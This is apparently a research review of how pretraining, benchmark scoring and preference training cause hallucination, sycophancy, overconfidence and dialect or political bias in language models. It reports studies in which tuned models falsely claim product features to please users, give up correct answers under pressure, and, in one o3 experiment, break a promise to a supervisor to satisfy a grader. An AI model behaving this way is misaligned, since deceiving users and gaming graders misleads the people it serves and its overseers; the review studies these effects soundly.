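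| Model | Right, no rubric | Wrong, no rubric | Right, told to guess | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Without a rubric, the method avoided roughly two to four wrong answers for each right answer it lost, yet it lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it improved every score.

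At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better if they had never answered. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

The experiment is better evidence for using penalties than for stating them in the prompt. The method also improved every model's score when Kalai and colleagues applied a penalty of 1 without mentioning it. Abstaining would be pointless when models are instructed to guess, so there the gains come from a slightly different method, in which the system picks the better of the two answers. But stating the penalty did help on its own, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18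 without any second answer.

No one trained a model in this experiment, so it cannot show that new scoring would lead to better training. The method also calls the model three times for each question, and the scores don't account for the extra computation. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could learn to account for written penalties and still guess in ordinary conversation. They also note that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out partial and hedged answers.

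### Cleaner data and familiar facts

Filtering the pretraining data can remove myths that a base model would otherwise repeat, such as the belief that coughing stops a heart attack. But it cannot supply a birthday that the text never mentions, and the theorems show that errors remain even when every training text is true. An aggressive filter could also cause more errors by discarding the only page that gives a fact. Kalai and colleagues did not train models on filtered data, so they establish a limit on what filtering can achieve but don't measure how much it helps in practice.

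Adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text does not solve the problem either. A calibrated model can abstain on a given question as often as writers do and still guess the rest of the time. The writers' rate of abstention may not reflect whether the model can answer correctly.

The theorems do not apply to the toxic text that Ouyang and colleagues proposed filtering out. They classify each text as either valid or an error, so they cannot capture a stereotype spread across many texts.

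Another proposal is to avoid fine-tuning a model on answers it does not know, an approach tried in FLAME and *R-Tuning*. The preprint cites an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on new information made hallucinations rarer at first and more common later. The length of training may therefore matter as well as its content, and a developer could stop before hallucinations become more common. The drawback of leaving out unfamiliar facts is that fine-tuning then cannot teach the model anything new.

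### Looking the answer up

With retrieval, the system searches a collection of documents or the web for facts and puts the results in the prompt before the model answers. A developer can add a new fact by changing the documents, without retraining, and a fact that appeared once or never in pretraining is no harder to use than a well-known one. Several studies cited in the preprint found that retrieval reduces hallucination.

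Retrieval does not change the reward for guessing when the search fails. Wei and colleagues' results with TruthRL are consistent with this argument, since replacing the right-or-wrong reward with a three-way one halved the errors of a model that already had retrieved documents. Retrieval with abstention therefore works better than retrieval alone. Search also does little for mistakes such as miscounted letters, and a document can support a false answer, as when GopherCite quoted the Red Bull slogan.

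OpenAI argues in its summary that language models will still need to abstain sometimes, even with better search and larger models. It acknowledges that some models get nearly everything right on simple tests such as SimpleQA, but real users also ask questions whose answers are unavailable or ambiguous, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it.

### How far leaderboards are to blame

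In *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*, the blogger russabbott argues that OpenAI's account of pretraining rests on a confusion between producing fluent language and producing valid statements. This criticism may be fair to the informal summary, but the theorem distinguishes the two. It treats every text in the set as plausible, separates the valid ones from the invalid ones, and shows that learning to imitate valid text does not teach a model to tell the difference.

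The claim about leaderboards has weaker support. Kalai and colleagues show that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, and they state that developers use such scores throughout development to choose data and algorithms as well as finished models. They do not measure how much this changes the models, which would require comparing similar training projects that were optimized for different scoring methods.

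Kalai and colleagues' own evidence suggests that benchmarks put limited pressure on developers. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, and the researchers acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Both happened while most benchmarks still rewarded guessing. Developers also choose their own training rewards, so they can penalize wrong answers whether or not public benchmarks do. Three of the four researchers work or worked at OpenAI, and an account that stresses public benchmarks puts less weight on OpenAI's own decisions.

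Leaderboards are also not the only source of the incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the finding about benchmarks and adds that reward models inherit raters' frequent preference for confident, fluent answers. If so, a developer could use a perfectly designed leaderboard and still instill the same habit through preference training.

Adding more hallucination tests may not help much on its own, because the existing ones have had little effect. The preprint quotes Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which reported that such tests "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

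### What has changed by late 2026

At least one prominent leaderboard has since changed its scoring. The Intelligence Index, from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, combines several tests. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining, and added a test of recalling facts without guessing. On that test, AA-Omniscience, a model's accuracy counted for 6.25% of the index and its hallucination rate for another 6.25%, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly.

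Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that by November 2026, in version 5.0.1, accuracy on this test counted for 10% and the hallucination rate for 5%. These weights still favour restraint. The earlier example of a model that is 95% accurate on 50 questions and 20% accurate on another 50 shows the effect in points on the 100-point index.

| Policy | From accuracy (10%) | From hallucination rate (5%) | Total | If accuracy counted for all 15% |
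|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 | 5.75 | 0 | 5.75 | 8.6 |
| Answer only the first 50 | 4.75 | 4.76 | 9.5 | 7.1 |

Answering every question wins if only accuracy counts, but clearly loses under the actual weights. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues wanted, since the penalty now affects a headline score. As *All evaluations* describes, Artificial Analysis also publishes a separate index for AA-Omniscience that subtracts points for hallucinations but not for declining to answer.

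The change is only partial because HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, makes up another 10% of the Intelligence Index and gives credit only for right answers. On that test, the model in the example would gain a point by guessing. A developer could therefore raise the total score by training a model to abstain on factual recall questions and guess on exam questions. It would still be unclear what the model does when a user asks a question that resembles neither.

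## Does preference training cause factual errors or only fail to remove them?

Kalai and colleagues trace factual errors to pretraining and to tests that reward guessing. If they are right, preference training mostly fails to remove errors that are already there. If it also creates errors, developers must also fix the feedback. InstructGPT made up less information than GPT-3 when working from a supplied text, but Wen and colleagues found that preference training made wrong answers more persuasive.

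The two views make different predictions about a model tested before and after tuning.

| Measurement | Tuning only fails to remove errors | Tuning causes errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model used to get right | Still right | Some become wrong |
| Confidence in wrong answers | Unchanged | Higher |
| Sycophancy | Present before the preference step | Appears or grows at that step |
| Harder training on the same feedback | Little effect | More errors |

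Preference tuning seems to add few false beliefs, but it makes models state doubtful claims more firmly, and in some settings it makes them contradict what they have learned. It can therefore cause hallucinations without reducing a model's knowledge.

### Confidence before and after tuning

The best-known evidence on calibration is OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that tuning harms calibration even when accuracy improves.

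Both can happen at once. Suppose a base model gives one date a probability of 60% and another 40%, and these probabilities match how often each date is right. If the reward model scores the first date higher by 0.2 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy answers with the first date 92% of the time. This raises the share of correct answers from 52% to 58%, but the model now assigns 92% probability to a date that is right only 60% of the time.

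*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that a Mistral base model and a version trained on demonstrations were better calibrated than a version that also went through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. The paper's explanation is that the first two learned from a proper scoring rule, which DPO does not use. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the base version of Llama 2 was well calibrated, while the chat version's answers depended more on how a question was worded.

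In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, to see which stage is responsible. They called an answer near-certain if the model gave its words an average probability of at least 95%. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Tülu 3 after | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
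|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Demonstrations | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Right-or-wrong rewards | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Huang and colleagues stress that the number of wrong answers given with near-certainty rose almost fourteenfold. Much of that rise occurred because the final model was near-certain about four times as often, including when it was right. The share of near-certain answers that were wrong also roughly tripled. Every training stage contributed, so preference training is only part of the cause.

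Huang and colleagues also tested whether the chat format caused the rise in near-certain errors by giving three tuned models the same bare prompts as their base models. The tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many of these errors as the base models. They conclude that changes to the models' parameters explain most of the rise, but in their figures, removing the chat format eliminated 49% to 85% of it. However, the models learned to respond to that format during tuning, so its effect is still a result of tuning.

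The study's exact numbers are unreliable, because one table shows tuned models as less accurate than their base models and another shows them as more accurate. The study is good evidence that tuning raises confidence in wrong answers, but it doesn't show whether tuning produces more wrong answers.

### When claims depart from beliefs

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that preference training causes factual errors. It tested small Llama models in a simulated shop before and after preference training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Users wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the price. The assistant's information showed that the feature was present, showed that it was absent, or did not mention it. The table gives the share of cases in which the 8-billion-parameter model claimed the feature was present.

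| What the assistant's information showed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common, so a buyer who trusted a "yes" would have been right 73% of the time before training and 39% afterwards. A model that always said "yes" would have been right 33% of the time.

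Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers about the feature. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims. It is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 when they are uncorrelated. Training raised it by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had become less inclined to report the truth, rather than less able to identify it.

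This is good evidence that preference training can cause false statements, but the model had an unusually strong incentive to make them in the shop. Training there raised the rates of four kinds of misleading language, such as unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead, by 27 to 58 percentage points, compared with 8 to 10 points across a wider range of assistant tasks.

### Whether sycophancy comes first

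Researchers have often blamed the preference step for sycophancy, which causes factual errors when a model gives up a correct answer to please a user. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three open models after each training stage. In one test, the models answered mathematical and medical questions, and a simulated user then objected with increasing force. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer.

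| Model | Base | After demonstrations | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 (8 billion) | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The preference step reduced this kind of sycophancy in two models and raised it slightly in the third. Yang and colleagues ran two more tests, one for agreement with users' opinions and one for flattery and validation in personal advice. The preference step raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. In the advice test, the biggest increase usually came from training on demonstrations.

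However, the demonstrations may have carried raters' preferences into the models before the preference step, because many were written by leading commercial models that had already been through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. An internal measure of sycophancy was also higher for preferred answers than for rejected ones in all three models' comparison data, so the preference step contained some pressure towards agreement. The study is strong evidence against blaming that step alone in small open models, but weaker evidence about whether human preferences are the original source.

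Before-and-after comparisons also don't separate the effects of the raters' choices, the reward model's mistakes and optimisation pressure, so each possible cause needs its own test.

### The raters' choices

Researchers can study raters' choices before anyone trains a model on them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the raters' choices. Other things equal, raters were somewhat more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs. They also favoured truthful answers.

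*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) revisited the question with three data sets and a grader that accounted for whether the user was right. Preferred answers were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Raters therefore reward flattery mainly in certain subjects and kinds of request, and how much they reward it also depends on their instructions.

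Both analyses are observational, so an unmeasured feature such as warmth could explain part of the effect. A cleaner experiment would show raters the same two answers and change only the opinion the user expresses in the prompt. If raters then switched their choice on a factual question, the answer's agreement with the user would be the cause.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest a second comparison. A person who writes a prompt and also rates the answers may prefer an answer that matches their own mistake. If so, other people rating the same answers should show less bias.

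### The reward model's mistakes

A reward model can reproduce its raters' bias or add bias of its own. Shapira and colleagues measured the combined effect of the two. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a first reply, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct information. They then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

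The reward models favoured correction on most questions, but on roughly 30–40% of them, they gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user's mistake. On those questions, they would train a model to confirm the mistake.

Their theory links this gap to the raters. It uses pairs of answers, one agreeing with the user and one correcting them, and averages the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer across all pairs. A reward model that exactly reproduces raters' choices favours agreement only when this average is positive. A few pairs in which raters overwhelmingly prefer the correction can therefore outweigh many in which they slightly prefer agreement. An imperfect reward model can fail to reproduce raters' preferences on those few pairs, and so favour agreement even when the raters' average does not.

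The experiment can't distinguish these cases because no one rated the 128 answers. Human ratings of the same answers would separate the reward model's mistakes from the raters' bias. If raters preferred correction where the reward model preferred agreement, more comparisons or a better reward model could help. If raters also preferred agreement, the reward model would have learned their bias, and more data of the same kind would not help.

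### The pressure of optimisation

Preference training makes whatever the reward favours more common, so it reduces errors when the reward is accurate and can increase them when the reward is biased. Suppose raters prefer agreement with a user's false claim 55% of the time, which gives agreement a reward advantage of 0.2. If the starting model agrees 10% of the time and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the optimal policy agrees 45% of the time. If the starting model is sure of the fact and agrees only 0.1% of the time, the optimal policy agrees only 0.7% of the time. Training on a biased reward therefore does the most damage where the model was already unsure.

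Strong pressure can also make training increase agreement even when the reward favors correction on average. In another invented example, every correcting answer scores 0.5. Of the agreeing answers, 95% score 0 and 5% are charming enough to score 1, so they average 0.05. At β = 1, training cuts the odds of agreement by about a third. Under the stronger pressure of β = 0.1, the exponential in the formula gives the few charming answers so much weight that the odds of agreement rise more than sevenfold.

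Shapira and colleagues tested the effect of optimisation by having a model write N answers to each question and keeping the one that a fixed reward model scored highest. As they raised N, and so selected harder for the reward, sycophancy increased on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others. This method isolates the effect of selection well, but it does not change the model. The difference between the two kinds of question helps explain the mixed results from Yang and colleagues, because the overall effect depends on how many of each a test contains.

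Huang and colleagues changed DPO to limit how far it could widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers when the model was uncertain. In long training runs on a Mistral model, this produced up to 35% fewer errors made with near certainty than ordinary DPO. Some of the overconfidence therefore comes from how far DPO widens the gap, and developers can reduce that overconfidence without collecting new ratings.

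### Errors without any raters

Training that rewards a model only for correct answers uses no human raters or learned reward model, so any errors that increase under it must have another cause. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models this way on about 40,000 mathematics problems. All four then declined unanswerable questions less often. On word problems with missing or contradictory information, one Qwen model's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. The training problems were all solvable, so the models were never rewarded for saying "I don't know".

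Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions and gave a point for answering "I don't know" to those. The Qwen model trained this way declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and its accuracy on school mathematics was 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary training. It also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, although it had trained only on mathematics. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the model may have learned to decline factual questions in general. Even so, the experiment shows that a reward can discourage admissions of ignorance without any human bias.

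Li and Ng claim more broadly that reinforcement learning for reasoning increases hallucination. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct answers on three hallucination tests, for an ordinary model and then for a related reasoning model.

| Comparison | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |
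| Qwen2.5-7B → version trained on R1's reasoning | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |

The largest drops are in models like the one in the last row, which learned by imitating R1's written reasoning rather than by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's reasoning model did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. The comparisons therefore show that some reasoning models hallucinate more, but they don't show that right-or-wrong rewards are the cause.

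Li and Ng's theoretical explanation has three parts:

- **Noisy learning.** When right answers are rare, most attempts earn nothing and teach the model nothing. If a model is right 1% of the time, the random variation in a single update is about ten times the size of the average update.
- **Forced exploration.** To find rare right answers, the model has to keep trying a wide range of unlikely ones, which raises the risk of false statements.
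- **Confident dead ends.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer always scores 0. It never sees a better score, so nothing pushes it to change.

The first and third parts better explain why training leaves errors in place than why it adds new ones, since a model that receives no signal does not change. The second could explain an increase in errors, but in Tülu 3, the stage that scored answers as right or wrong narrowed the range of first words the model considered, while errors made with near certainty increased. More direct explanations are that training rewards guessing and credits false remarks when the final answer is right.

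### Learning what the grader wants

A model trained for long enough against a grader might learn to pursue the grader's approval itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The method has three steps:

1. Train one copy of the model on invented documents stating that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty.
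2. Train a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
3. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told the grader rewards finishing | Told the grader rewards honesty |
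|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The researchers repeated the comparison with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly chose the style attributed to the grader over the one attributed to users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so a growing tendency to obey any authority would not explain the pattern.

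The experiment measured broken promises and coding style, not the rate of factual errors, and OpenAI did not release the model in the form tested. The results suggest that faults in a grader matter more as training continues. They also give some support to repairing the feedback, because the late version of the model was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

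### How to separate the causes

One experiment could separate all three causes, and most of it would need no training. Researchers would start from a model trained only on demonstrations written by people, which keeps out preferences inherited from other models. They would have it write a fixed set of answers to each factual question, then score every answer in four ways:

- from the choices of hurried raters
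- from the choices of raters with time and sources
- with a reward model trained on the hurried raters' choices
- with an answer key

The formula for the optimal policy then gives the error rate for each set of scores at any value of β. Errors that appear with the hurried raters' own scores but not with the better-equipped raters' scores come from the raters' working conditions. Any additional errors that appear with the reward model's scores come from inaccuracies in the reward model. Errors that appear only at low values of β come from strong optimisation amplifying small faults in the scores.

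Actual training runs would still have to confirm the result, because a model in training writes new answers that nobody has rated. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) uses a suitable design for such runs. It changes only the training method and keeps the starting model and the source of training problems the same.

The result would show developers where to spend their money. If most of the errors come from the conditions raters work under, the remedy is to give raters more time and information. If most come from the reward model, it needs more comparisons or access to sources. If the errors appear only under strong optimization pressure, a larger KL penalty would be the cheapest remedy.

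## Does preference training remove bias or only its visible signs?

Raters with more time and better sources can catch more factual errors, but they can correct a bias only if they can see it. A model might describe African Americans warmly when a prompt mentions them, yet suggest worse jobs for people who write in African American English. If raters see the warm descriptions but never compare the job suggestions, training improves only the descriptions.

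The evidence suggests that preference training mainly removes the visible signs of bias. In the one direct before-and-after comparison below, human feedback made a model's explicit statements about race much more favourable but had no clear effect on its judgements of people who use the dialect.

### Why tests of bias disagree

Researchers measure bias in several ways, and each can miss what another finds.

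| Test | What researchers compare | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | The probabilities a model gives to a stereotyped sentence and its opposite | How the model treats users or job applicants |
| Matched prompts | Answers to two prompts that differ only in a name or a dialect | Bias that depends on some other cue |
| Allocation tasks | Who gets a job or a prison sentence | Demeaning language that changes no decision |
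| Paired political prompts | Answers to similar requests from the left and the right | Opinions the model volunteers in other conversations |

A model can show little racial bias on one hiring test and much more on another. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5, yes-or-no questions about short texts. When paired texts differed only in a person's first name, all 19 models called people with Black names hireable more often than people with White names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. When the texts differed only in dialect, all 19 called the writer hireable less often if the text was in African American English, by an average of 30.5 points. An employer who checked a hiring tool only with names would conclude that it slightly favoured Black applicants and would miss the bias against the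 dialect.

Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models against discrimination by name because auditors look for it, and have overcorrected. The study did not compare models before and after tuning, so this remains a hypothesis. The dialect result for hiring comes from only 15 pairs of texts, which Törnberg constructed from a list of dialect features, so the gap in ordinary writing may be smaller.

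The choice of statistic also affects how biased a model appears. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate tweets in African American English and standard English versions of the same tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. One of their measures, Cohen's d, divides the average difference between the two ratings by the standard deviation of the differences. Another, the average absolute difference, ignores the direction of the differences. If a model rates one dialect tweet a point below its standard English version and another a point above, the first measure is zero and the second is one point. When the models saw both versions together, a small Llama model had a lower Cohen's d than GPT-4o-mini but a larger average absolute difference.

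Showing the two versions together also increased the bias. In DeepSeek-V3, Cohen's d was about 52% higher on average than when the model rated each tweet alone. Some Llama models did not show a consistent increase. A tool that ranks applicants against each other may therefore be more biased than a test that rates them separately would suggest.

### What human feedback changed

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, a successor trained on human feedback. They placed tweets in African American English or standard English in prompts such as "a person who says this tends to be" and measured how likely each model was to continue with adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent". Because the prompts never mentioned race, differences between the results for the two dialects showed the model's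 covert stereotypes. They measured overt stereotypes by asking about African Americans directly.

The table shows how favourable the five most strongly associated adjectives were, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Stereotypes | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt (the prompt mentions race) | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert (the prompt contains only the dialect) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

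The change in overt associations is large and statistically significant, while the change in covert associations is neither. Hofmann and colleagues correctly conclude that feedback training widens the gap between the two, but it does so by improving the overt associations rather than worsening the covert ones.

These associations also affected decisions. In invented trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted the defendant 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These averages come mostly from older models without feedback training, so they don't show how feedback training affected the prejudice.

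Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback data sets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The formula for the optimal policy shows why the prejudice could therefore survive training. Suppose a starting model recommends hiring speakers of standard English 80% of the time and equally qualified speakers of African American English 50% of the time, so the odds differ by a factor of four. If the reward model scores "hire" 0.2 higher than "reject" for everyone and β = 0.1, training multiplies both odds by e², or about 7.4, and the rates become 97% and 88%. The gap falls from 30 percentage points to 9, but the odds still differ by a factor of four. Better raters would not change this if they never compared how the model treats the two dialects.

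Real reward models may themselves be biased against some dialects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier work which found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on average for texts in African American English and often scored such texts lower. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) studies this problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* adds that the dialect makes up at most 0.18% of documents in major pretraining data sets, and that filters remove a disproportionate share of it. Filtering out toxic text, one of the remedies OpenAI proposed with InstructGPT, could therefore leave models with less ordinary writing in the dialect to learn from.

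### Whether overt bias has really gone

Dialect prejudice persists in later tests, but the evidence that overt bias has faded is mixed. Kondapally and colleagues told models which dialect each tweet was in. This label increased bias in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini when the two versions of a tweet appeared side by side, but reduced it in DeepSeek-V3 and the small Llama model when tweets appeared alone.

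Kondapally and colleagues present the increase as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' findings, but Hofmann's experiment named a race, while Kondapally's named a dialect. A model could have learned to speak carefully about African Americans without learning to do the same when a dialect is named.

Favourable language can also carry a stereotype. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models kept stereotyped associations about African Americans' upbringings but expressed them in extremely positive terms. A test that measures only positivity would count that as an improvement.

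### Whose opinions reward models favour

Training on a biased reward can add bias as well as leave existing bias in place. Elle's audit *Reward Model Perspectives* (October 2025) put survey questions to seven openly available reward models and converted their scores for each answer into shares, as the Bradley–Terry rule does for a pair of answers. It then compared these shares with the answers of different groups of people, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

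The reward models' overall match with participants in PRISM, the 75-country survey, ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. A high match can be misleading, because a reward model that gives every answer a similar score will resemble a divided public even if it has learned nothing about people's views. The ranking of groups by how well they match is more informative. On American survey questions, the seven models tended to match the same groups well and the same groups badly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and did worse with some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

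Some reward models also favoured stereotypes, and again the result depended on the test. UltraRM did well on BBQ, where the right answer is often "unknown", but on StereoSet, which offers a choice of sentences, it preferred the stereotyped one across all demographic groups. One item there describes an Arab man and offers one sentence calling him a pacifist and another calling him a probable terrorist. Another model, Beaver, never chose "unknown" on BBQ.

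Elle tried to steer the reward models by adding a description of a person, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or a question and answer that identified the group. The effects were very small, and most models matched the target groups better without these additions. Steering made two models more likely to reward stereotyped text and one less likely.

Elle collected most of the audit's data in 2024. The audit is good evidence that reward models can contain social bias, but it does not show how much of that bias reaches the finished assistant, because Elle did not train language models with these rewards.

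### Leanings from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so its preferences come from that model as well as from raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained two of these models with the same preference data. The one built from Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built from Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

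To confirm the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. The Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, while the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships. With about 77,000 comparisons, this gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. With around 100,000, it became small, but a similar gap remained between models built from Alibaba's Qwen and the other two.

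This is strong evidence that the reward depends on more than the quality of the raters. But it concerns broad values and does not show that reward models inherit prejudice against particular groups. The starting model can influence training through both the reward model built from it and the KL penalty.

### How optimisation exaggerates a majority

Training can also distort raters' preferences when the reward model is accurate. As the grieving example showed, a low β turns a modest majority into near-unanimity. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that distortion remains even when β is 1 and the reward model perfectly reflects people's preferences. The policy's odds of choosing one answer over another are then the raters' odds multiplied by the starting model's. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, how often the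 policy chooses A still depends heavily on the starting model.

| Starting model gives A | Optimal policy gives A |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 93% |
| 99% | 99.3% |

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model practically ignores the minority. The first row shows that the starting model can also override a majority. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, its preference between the two was often close to 0% or 100%. These percentages may overstate how one-sided the model's opinions are, because many differently worded answers can express the same view.

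Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a reward for spreading probability across answers:

maximise: average of [reward − log(new probability of the answer)].

The optimal policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, which reproduces the 60/40 split exactly. But if the rule applied to every possible string of words, it would also spread probability over gibberish. The practical version therefore uses the rule only for answers that have at least a minimum probability under the starting model, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest.

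On Llama-2-7B with β = 1, the method reduced a measure of mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. But the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens (words or parts of words), and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose from 4.82 to 5.64.

Preference matching also reproduces any stereotype the raters share, though it greatly reduces the exaggeration. In the earlier nurse example, the policy would write the nurse as a woman 60% of the time instead of about 98%.

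### Companies' tests of political slant

Developers have focused more on political slant than on dialect bias, partly because of government pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against what it called "woke AI".

OpenAI set out its own definition of political bias and a test for it in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). According to a summary by the Civic Tech Field Guide, its models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. When biased, they most often gave personal opinions, covered one side more fully or echoed the user's charged language. OpenAI reported 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models.

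Anthropic tests models for political bias with pairs of prompts that ask about the same subject from opposing positions, and has reported results for each new model since February 2025. The test measures how well answers engage with opposing views and how often the model refuses, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

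Each company reported good results for its own models on a test it had designed. Anthropic's main grader was a Claude model, which could favour answers in Claude's style, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade answers to 250 of the prompts as a check. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted answers that sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether an unhelpful answer counts as even-handed.

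Outside researchers have instead judged bias by what users perceive. In work described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many of the models seem more neutral to users. This suggests that developers can reduce perceived slant without new training, but it does not show that the underlying tendency has gone.

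### Repairing the reward

One way to make a reward fairer is to require matched answers to score alike. A developer takes an answer, changes only the name or dialect, and adds a charge to the reward model's training:

λ × (score of the original − score of the altered version)².

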